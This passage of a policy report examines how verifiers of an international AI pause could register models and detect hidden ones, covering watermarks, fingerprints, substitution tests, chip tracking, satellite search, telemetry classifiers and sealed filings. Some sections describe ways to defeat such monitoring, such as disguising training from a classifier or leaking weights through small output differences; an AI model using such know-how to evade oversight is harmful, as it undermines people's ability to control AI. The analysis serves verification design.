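| None | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Compression to 8 bits per parameter | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| Removal of 20% of the weights | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| Half-and-half merge with an unmarked model | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| 2,500 steps of full further training on web text | 22% | 29% | Not tested |
| *False alarms allowed on unmarked text* | *5%* | *5%* | *1%* |

Most of the watermarks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested survived compression well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) overstate this result in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* when they cite it as evidence that compression can make watermarks undetectable. Compression did more damage to the *MarkTune* watermark, which the detector then missed in a quarter of texts. *OpenStamp* (2026) also finds that watermarks survive compression but that further training weakens all of them.

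More recent work confirms that further training can greatly weaken a watermark. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, started with a watermarked version of Llama 3.1 8B whose texts the detector recognised about 98% of the time. After ordinary further training in a subject such as German or mathematics, the rate fell to between 15% and 25% in that subject and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. They also found that simulating a merge at every step while planting the watermark partly protected it against merging, raising detection after one common merging method by 25 percentage points on average.

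These rates are for single texts, but a verifier that can use the model could collect hundreds. If the detector flags 22% of a watermarked model's texts and falsely flags 5% of unmarked ones, it would flag about 22 of 100 texts from the watermarked model. It would flag about five of 100 from an unmarked model, and rarely more than ten. A watermark too weak to trace one essay could therefore identify a model, if the verifier has checked the false-alarm rate on similar unmarked models.

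Watermarks can't help much against a developer that hides a model, because the developer decides what to mark and still has the unmarked original. They are more useful for copies that the developer distributes openly. If Mistral had put a different watermark in each customer's copy of Miqu, it might have been able to trace the leak from the model's output alone.

### Recognising a model by its answers

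If a developer won't show its weights, the verifier can send prompts and study the replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that this kind of test needs only ordinary API access, while weight comparisons have mostly worked on models whose weights were already open.

A developer can mark a model by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, which the verifier sends later. In the tests reported in *FPEdit* (2025), unmarked models never gave the secret reply, and marked models nearly always gave it after compression. Marked models gave it less often as the researchers merged in more of an unmarked model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models still gave the right reply after further training on general instructions or medical conversations.

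A verifier can also use preferences that a model already has, so the developer doesn't have to plant anything. The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) starts with a request for a random word and builds prompts that bring out a model's preferences. It then counts the differences between those preferences and a known model's. If the verifier compares 100 two-way choices, unrelated models should agree on about 50, give or take five, so agreement on 80 would be strong evidence that the models are related.

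Most of these results come from the inventors' own tests on models far smaller than frontier models. Before relying on a fingerprint, a verifier should demand trials at least as varied as those in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which cover further training, removing weights, two levels of compression, and merging models in nine proportions.

### When one model imitates another

A model trained to imitate another's answers may gain many of its abilities without sharing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues treat two such models as independent, so their test would be correct under that definition if it found no relationship. Casper and colleagues list imitation among the cases that current methods for tracing ancestry neglect.

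Suppose that a company uses its prohibited trillion-parameter model to write 10 billion tokens of answers, then deletes the model in front of the verifier. It trains an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on those answers, which takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

or one 20,000th of the computation that went into the deleted model. A weight comparison would correctly trace the new model to the open-weight one and show no link to the deleted one. The new model would probably be weaker than the one it imitated, but it might still be above the agreed level.

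The agreement therefore has to decide whether the new model is a derivative. If a derivative must share weights with the original, the new model isn't one. If training on another model's outputs is enough, the verifier will need training records to prove it, and the agreement will have to set a minimum amount of such outputs, because most new models learn from some of the AI-written text on the web. A third option is to ignore ancestry and screen each model for what it can do. This is the safest rule for deciding which models to hold, because nobody has to prove where a model came from. Developers should still have to declare when they deliberately train on a registered model's outputs, so that the verifier knows which models to screen first.

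Watermarks may provide some evidence that one model was trained to imitate another. One way to plant a watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues describe is to train a model on another model's watermarked text, so the watermark can pass to the second model through text alone. But further training could weaken the watermark, and *MarkTune* does not test imitation between models with different architectures.

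### Checking the model that answers customers

Even if the declared file is genuine, the company's servers could be running a different model. Researchers have studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly answers some requests with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service.

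The usual check compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts resemble normal traffic so that the provider can't recognise them as a test and send them to the right model.

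An honest provider can fail such checks because it uses different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The tester runs its own copy of the declared model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(sᵢ − Hᵢ)/√(Σσᵢ²)

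Here sᵢ is the surprise at the i-th piece of the answer, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece. Hᵢ is the average surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and σᵢ² is its variance. The tester chooses the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

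The trial used nearly 144,000 answers, including some from 26 apparently honest services that offered one of two open-weight models and some from six substitute models. With 200 requests, the test falsely flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a substitute, in 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. The test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of the combinations, and the median was 99%. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests caught none in the settings where the researchers tried them with 10% substitution.

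The new test failed almost completely in one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the declared model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The test caught none of the cheats at a 10% substitution rate and 7% at 25%. When another company served the same old version, the test caught 69% and 98% at the same rates. A verifier therefore can't assume that a good average result applies to the particular swap a developer might make.

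False alarms also add up. An honest service with a 6.9% false-alarm rate that faced a test every month would have a

1 − 0.931¹² ≈ 58%

chance of at least one alarm in a year. If the verifier acted only when an immediate second test also raised an alarm, that would fall to about 6%, but a test that catches 69% of cheats would then catch only about 48%.

These studies are mainly about providers that save money by using a cheaper model. A company that broke a pause agreement would more likely run a prohibited model under a permitted one's name. *API-TAIL* wasn't designed for that case, so the verifier would need separate trials. A verifier with access to the servers could also hash the model file the servers load, then use the model's answers to check that they are running that file. Neither check covers a model that only staff use on other machines.

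### A file that nobody presents

Each of these tests needs either a weights file or a model that answers prompts. A gap in the family tree might point to a hidden model, but only if some of its descendants are on the register. If a hidden model has no declared relatives, identity tests have nothing to compare, so the verifier has to look for the computing that produced it or the machines that run it.

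## Tests for finding undeclared training and data centres

To find a model left off the register, the verifier can look for the chips that trained or run it, then for the sites that house them, and finally for evidence of what the chips are doing.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns the world's AI chips from sellers' accounts, analysts' research and press reports. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these estimates to judge how much a verifier could learn from public information. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

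These figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. An inspector counting chips in a warehouse would have to make the same conversion.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Honest declarations from these five would therefore cover most of this computing power, but they wouldn't show who was using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates only that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end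 of 2025. Cloud companies have much better information about their customers, so an agreement should require them to report it.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Trade records give some support to these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A verifier could compare import and export records for other trades in the same way.

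Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could train the trillion-parameter model described earlier in three and a half days.

### Finding the buildings

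Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch looks for data centres in news reports and satellite images, then estimates their size from further images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Much of the computing power missing from the first count was evidently at sites Epoch hadn't got to yet, rather than at hidden ones.

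Even a well-documented site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, but labels the identification of Google DeepMind as its user "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

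A verifier looking for an unreported site would probably begin with satellite images. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
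| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Many ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

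Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, gives the main experimental support for a limit of about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test had nothing to show about sites between 3.2 and 10. Four misses also can't establish that small sites are invisible. A program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time:

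0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Infrared images can help, because a data centre that runs day and night stays at nearly the same temperature. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A site with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records at all.

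Images and electricity records are mainly useful for deciding which places to visit. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. This is probably an undercount, but an inspectorate could plausibly visit that many over a few years. The same estimates give 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of American businesses are large enough to use that much power. During a visit, inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows from the IAEA.

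All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Building underground removes the visible signs, and sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment work only near a site already under suspicion. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines seabed sites, whose detectability nobody had seriously investigated.

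The smallest site that satellites can detect also depends on heat rather than computing power, and each generation of chips does more computing per watt. Epoch expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028, which would raise its computing power per megawatt from about 840 H100-equivalents to nearly 2,300. A 10-megawatt site with the same mix of chips would go from 8,400 H100-equivalents to about 23,000 without becoming easier to detect.

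### What an unseen site could train

Suppose that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 40% of this, the same effective speed as in earlier examples. In 30 days, a site with 10,000 of them could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Whether that matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the plan by Scher and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China, and 10²⁵ in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

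| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A verifier enforcing a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could ignore sites too small for satellites to pick out. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a one-megawatt site that resembles a supermarket could exceed it in a month. The lower limit would prevent a larger share of dangerous training if everyone obeyed it, but the verifier would be much less likely to catch a party that didn't.

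Even a high limit would have to come down as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before other parts of enforcement. They add that training methods that need less communication between chips make it easier to spread a run over several sites, so ten buildings with 1,000 H100s each might do the work of one with 10,000.

### Balancing the account at a declared site

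A developer might not need a secret building if it could slip a prohibited run in among permitted work at a site the verifier already knows. The verifier can check for this with a version of the nuclear material balance:

unexplained computation = chips × effective speed × time − computation used by declared work

For a site with 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the first part is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

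A 5% error in the account could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one run at a limit of 10²⁵ or 15 runs at a limit of 10²⁴. To notice a single run, the verifier would need an error below about 3% for the 10²⁵ limit, or 0.3% for the 10²⁴ limit. This isn't a problem at a limit of 10²⁷, because the whole site couldn't reach it in 90 days.

A verifier's account can easily be wrong by 5%. This happens if the verifier assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed and they actually achieve 42%. Faults, restarts and abandoned experiments also use chip time that a developer may not have recorded well. The chip count can be wrong too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for unlisted owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

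More frequent accounts would help if the errors were random. Suppose that each day's account has a typical error of 5% and that the errors are independent. Over 90 days they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total falls to

5%/√90 ≈ 0.5%

or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the developer consistently understates how fast its chips run, the error stays at 5% however often the verifier repeats the calculation. The verifier should therefore measure the speed itself, by running test jobs on randomly chosen chips.

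### Telling training from other work

The account would be more reliable if the verifier could see what kind of work each chip was doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's routine readings are enough to show this. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. None of the readings reveals the model's weights or its training data.

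The researchers collected readings from about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, including laptop and data-centre chips. The runs included training, answering prompts with finished models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to detect whether a chip was training a model. It classified 98.2% of 30-second samples correctly, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work. Collecting the readings didn't slow the chips, whereas a more detailed method they cite makes the work at least 13 times slower.

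Training is hard to disguise because it takes more computation for each piece of text than answering prompts does. To answer a prompt, a model makes a forward pass through its layers. In training it must also work backwards to calculate how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. On average, it recognised about 95% of the work disguised in ways it hadn't seen. It did worst when the evader had studied its inner workings, and in one such case caught less than half. A verifier should therefore keep its own version secret and retrain it regularly.

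These results are impressive, but the largest test used only eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to disguise than training on one, partly because of the traffic between the chips. Larger runs may therefore be easier to recognise, but only a full-scale test could confirm this.

If 100,000 chips were all doing permitted work, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would flag about 3,100 of them at any moment. The verifier should therefore look for large groups of chips that stay flagged for days. Finding such a group would show that the chips were training a model, but not that they were violating the agreement, because a pause may allow smaller runs. The verifier would still need the developer's records to find out what the chips were training.

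The method also works only if the readings are genuine. A customer renting chips has little control over the readings because the cloud company runs the machines. A company that owns its chips, however, could send the verifier false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need hardware that protects the readings on the chip, a signed channel to the verifier, and a way to check that nobody has altered the monitoring software.

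### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. A device on those cables would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would keep the traffic itself. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would rerun the declared work and check that it gave the same output. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one:

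1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Either side might suspect the other of tampering with a processor, so the device doesn't require both to trust the same one. Each side provides some of the equipment and watches the rest through passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre but can't change the message. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result.

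Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token wrapped in 200 bytes of data. That comes to about 1.26 million terabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the developer would pay

1,260,000/28 × €500 = €22.5 million

which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They call this a pessimistic upper bound, because the developer could package and compress the data far more efficiently.

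Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months, but it would then have to withstand attacks by specialists. The design assumes that guards, cameras or inspectors stop information from leaving by any other route. Some information could still leak through the monitored cables, because AI models don't always give the same output when rerun, and someone could hide a message in the small differences. In the worst case, a large model's weights could leak this way within days. Recent progress in making outputs repeatable may prevent most of this leakage.

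The device is meant to keep the results of secret work inside the cluster, not to prevent the work. It would be useful against a developer that wanted to sell access to a hidden model, but less useful under a pause on training, because a developer could train a model inside the cluster, leave it there, and start using it when the pause ended.

### A running model and a stored copy

The chip readings and traffic records would start too late to capture the training of models that already existed when the agreement began. The verifier could try to catch a developer running one of these models, but the trillion-parameter model described earlier needs only 25 H100s. At a kilowatt each, the rate in the earlier table, they would draw 25 kilowatts, or one 400th of the level at which satellites become reliable. If they ran for a whole year at the effective speed used for training, they would perform

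25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

which is below even the strictest training limit in the table. Scher and colleagues would also monitor groups of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That would cover these 25 chips but not the seven that could run a compressed version.

Chip readings at a declared site could show that a model was answering prompts, but not which model it was. If it wasn't the declared model, rerunning a sample of the work in the traffic records would probably reveal the mismatch. A company serving millions of customers would therefore have trouble hiding a prohibited model, but a few researchers could easily use one undetected on a single server at an undeclared site.

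A stored copy of a model's weights uses no computing power. The traffic device might record someone sending the weights out of a monitored cluster, but it couldn't reveal a copy sent out before the device was installed.

### What chip tracking and informants add

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is a temporary problem if the verifier tracks every new chip from the factory. A verifier could do this because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Once all new chips are tracked, the verifier would only have to find those that were already missing when the agreement began.

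This is a good reason to start tracking before an agreement exists, but up to a million missing chips would be a large backlog. Tracking can also fail after a chip leaves the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a chip could report a false location, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this. The smuggling into China shows that buyers will go to great lengths to get chips, though it happened under export controls, which are weaker than tracking each chip.

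Chip smuggling also gives a rough idea of how much human sources can uncover. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is about 45% of Epoch's median estimate of the total, and less than a fifth of its highest estimate. Intelligence agencies may know of more, but much of the public evidence came out after the chips had shipped.

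As with secret training runs, informants are more likely to expose a large site than a single server. Suppose that satellites, chip records and informants would each have a 40% chance of exposing a site with 10,000 H100s. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If three independent detection methods each had only a 5% chance of exposing a single server, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 14%. These percentages are invented, and the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because an operator careful enough to hide from satellites would probably choose its staff carefully too. Researchers don't have good figures to replace them. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about its own model of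 them.

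## How a joint register could be assembled and checked

Chip records, satellite images, weight comparisons and informants would each give a verifier some evidence of what developers hold. The verifier would still have to combine that evidence into one list and decide when the list was complete enough to rely on. Several research groups have designed verification systems for AI agreements, most of which account for computing. A pause or decommissioning agreement would also have to account for the models that the computing has already produced.

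### What the design studies count

Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has to establish that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. For the first, it checks that each model came from the training its developer describes, and then tests the model. For the second, it accounts for all the work done at known data centres and looks for hidden ones. Evidence would come from six layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

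This is a good plan for catching large training runs, but it covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss a finished model in storage or one running on 25 chips. Some layers are also closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers solve a long list of problems.

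*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an accounting method in which each data centre would keep a registry of what its chips had done. The verifier would confirm some of the entries, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours were unaccounted for to allow a prohibited run. The registry lists jobs, but every model comes from a job, so the verifier could compare it with a register of models. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Most of the other methods need years of research, though giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

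The nearest thing to a register of models is a database described in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It would record each model's fingerprint, its maker, its test results and the computation behind it, including the computation used for earlier models that went into it. The report also describes a ledger inside the hardware that would record a model's fingerprint and the time whenever a chip loaded the model. Running an undeclared model on a monitored chip would expose it, because its fingerprint would appear in the ledger but not in the register.

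Nobody has shown how to secure such a ledger against a state that tampers with its own chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They are more doubtful that states could verify that a disclosure is complete. They point out that if states promised to share all their research of a certain kind, it might be impossible to know whether some had stayed secret. They suggest covering every possible source of the information, or collecting several kinds of evidence that would be hard to falsify together.

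Two other proposals would register models before they exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers give notice of a large training run and cloud companies check the notice before providing the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, well below the 10²⁴ at which they would ban training. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a single server with eight H100s would reach the lower limit in

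10²²/(8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds

or 36 days. The authorities would therefore have a file on almost every significant new model. But the draft agreement lets people keep using current AI, so it has less need of a list of old models than a decommissioning agreement would.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, and several would also suit a register. They include full-time auditors inside AI companies, a duty to keep records and disclose them on request, and statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. The auditors have a precedent in the inspectors whom American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. He cites an estimate that a cluster of this size is more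 than researchers needed to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models.

In their paper on cooperation between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues turn policy goals into claims that someone can check, then sort the methods into three groups, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. "This company holds 12 models above the threshold" is one such claim, but every design leaves part of it to trust. No design can account for a stored model that predates the monitoring, so the verifier has to search old records, ask people about the model, and give the developer a reason to disclose it.

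### Repeating part of a training run

Old records are useful only if they are accurate. Harack and colleagues distinguish a training plan, which sets out the data, code and settings in advance, from a training transcript, which records what happened, including the checkpoints. A proof of training is evidence that the training recorded in the transcript produced the model.

The most direct check is to repeat part of the run. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, trains it on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the second. Small differences are normal, but a large one suggests that the transcript is false.

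The trillion-parameter model described earlier took 35 days to train on 100,000 H100s. If its developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the run would consist of 840 segments of 100,000 chip-hours each. Repeating eight of them would take a verifier with 1,000 chips about 33 days.

Repetition also helps with completeness, because a developer could hide one run inside another. Suppose the model really took 25 days, and the developer used the other ten to train a second model that it didn't declare. The account of chip time would balance. But ten days of the transcript would describe training that never happened, and eight random segments would have a

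1 − (25/35)⁸ ≈ 93%

chance of including at least one false hour. If the developer had instead stretched the whole log, every segment would take less computing than it claimed.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a developer could try to design data and code that fool a partial repetition, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting them as an unsolved problem. Second, most developers probably haven't kept enough checkpoints for existing models. If they kept one a day, repeating a single segment would take 2.4 million chip-hours, or 100 days on the verifier's 1,000 chips. Repetition will therefore work much better for models trained after an agreement requires developers to keep hourly checkpoints.

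### The order of the steps

The table sets out one possible sequence, with day 0 as the day the agreement takes effect. The dates are illustrative.

| Step | When | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records and stop deleting models | First day of talks | Scher's record-keeping duty, extended to models because of Iraq's undocumented destruction |
| Agree what counts | Before day 0 | Inference, except that Harack and colleagues count inherited computation |
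| All developers file at once | Day 30 | Inference |
| Compare the filings with other records | Days 30–90 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for chip use; inference from Iraq's suppliers for the rest |
| Accept corrections without penalty | Days 30–90 | Inference from Syria's amendments |
| Ask questions and interview staff | From day 91 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher; the delay is an inference |
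| Register new models | Before training | UN Scientific Advisory Board and Scher and colleagues |
| Inspect on suspicion | From day 91 | Scher and colleagues and Scher |

The rule for counting computation matters most for models derived from other models. An agreement could cover every set of weights that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to produce, including the computation used to produce the models it was derived from. This would cover a version of a large model made in an afternoon, which a rule counting only that afternoon's computation would exclude.

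Each set of weights would get one permanent identifier. Its entry would list its hash, parents, internal code names, and the location and named custodian of every copy. Checkpoints from one run could share an entry if each had its own line and hash.

The register would be stronger if it were also a list of what developers may run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a rule requiring approval for every AI system before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. Running an unlisted model would then be a violation, whether or not the model was dangerous.

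No counting rule reaches developers in countries that stay out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A register covering only those two would therefore be useful at first but less so each year. It could at least require their companies to list any copies of their models they keep abroad.

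### Filing without showing rivals the list

If one developer files first and its rivals see its list, they can shorten their own lists to match. Filing at the same moment prevents this, and sealing the filings removes the need to trust whoever collects them. To seal its filing, each developer publishes only a hash of its declaration, which would expose any later change. The declaration has to include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could guess plausible lists, hash each one and look for a match.

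A developer can also seal each entry separately. Suppose each developer gets 1,024 slots, fills as many as it needs, marks the rest as blank, and adds a different random number to every slot. It hashes each slot, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, and publishes only that hash. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the developer can later prove what was in any slot by revealing the slot's contents and ten other hashes. Outsiders learn nothing about the remaining slots, including how many are blank.

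When the verifier finds evidence of a model, the developer has to open the entry that covers it or admit that it has none. The developer can't add an entry later and claim that it was on the list all along.

A pause agreement needs more than sealed entries, because someone has to read every entry to decide which models must stop. A small staff could read them in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection, while rivals and foreign governments received only the final hashes. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

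Harack and colleagues propose testing the models themselves in a neutral country, at a data centre that both sides would inspect and guard. Each side might keep the right to wipe the data centre's memory. If a test needed human judgement, an assessor could examine the material inside and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any AI company.

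Cryptography can replace some of this access. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, similarly argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran. Developers needn't be the only ones to hold these records. A developer might prove that the computation in its register entries adds up to the total in its chip logs. This sum is short, so it should be far easier to prove than a claim about how a trillion-parameter model behaves. The proof would not reveal a run that the developer had removed from both the entries and the logs.

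Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a computer works on it, could be used for some of these checks now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that current versions probably can't withstand every attack a state could mount.

Listing every copy's location and custodian would make this register even more useful to spies than one that only described the models. The locations could stay with the developers in a sealed annex, which inspectors would open on site. The verifier would then find it harder to notice that two companies had listed a data centre and a third had left it out, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for not showing thieves where the copies are.

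Even published totals can reveal who is ahead. If only two companies file, each can subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's. The verifier should publish totals only when enough companies have filed to prevent this, and should never publish the capability of the best model.

Antitrust law is a separate obstacle. Competitors who share product plans and agree to hold products back are doing roughly what that law exists to stop. Sealed filing keeps the plans from rivals, but it doesn't make an agreement to withhold products lawful. Companies should therefore get clearance before setting up a voluntary scheme. In the United States, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge the arrangement. A law that required the filings and the pause would mostly remove the problem.

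### One developer's filing

On day 30, an invented company called Larkfield declares 12 models, three of them base models and nine made from those three. They exist in 96 copies at five sites. The heads of training, research, storage, security and finance each sign a statement for their own division, a variation on the statements Scher suggests.

On day 52 a storage engineer learns that a contractor still has a copy of one of the 12. Larkfield adds the copy, bringing the total to 97, and pays nothing.

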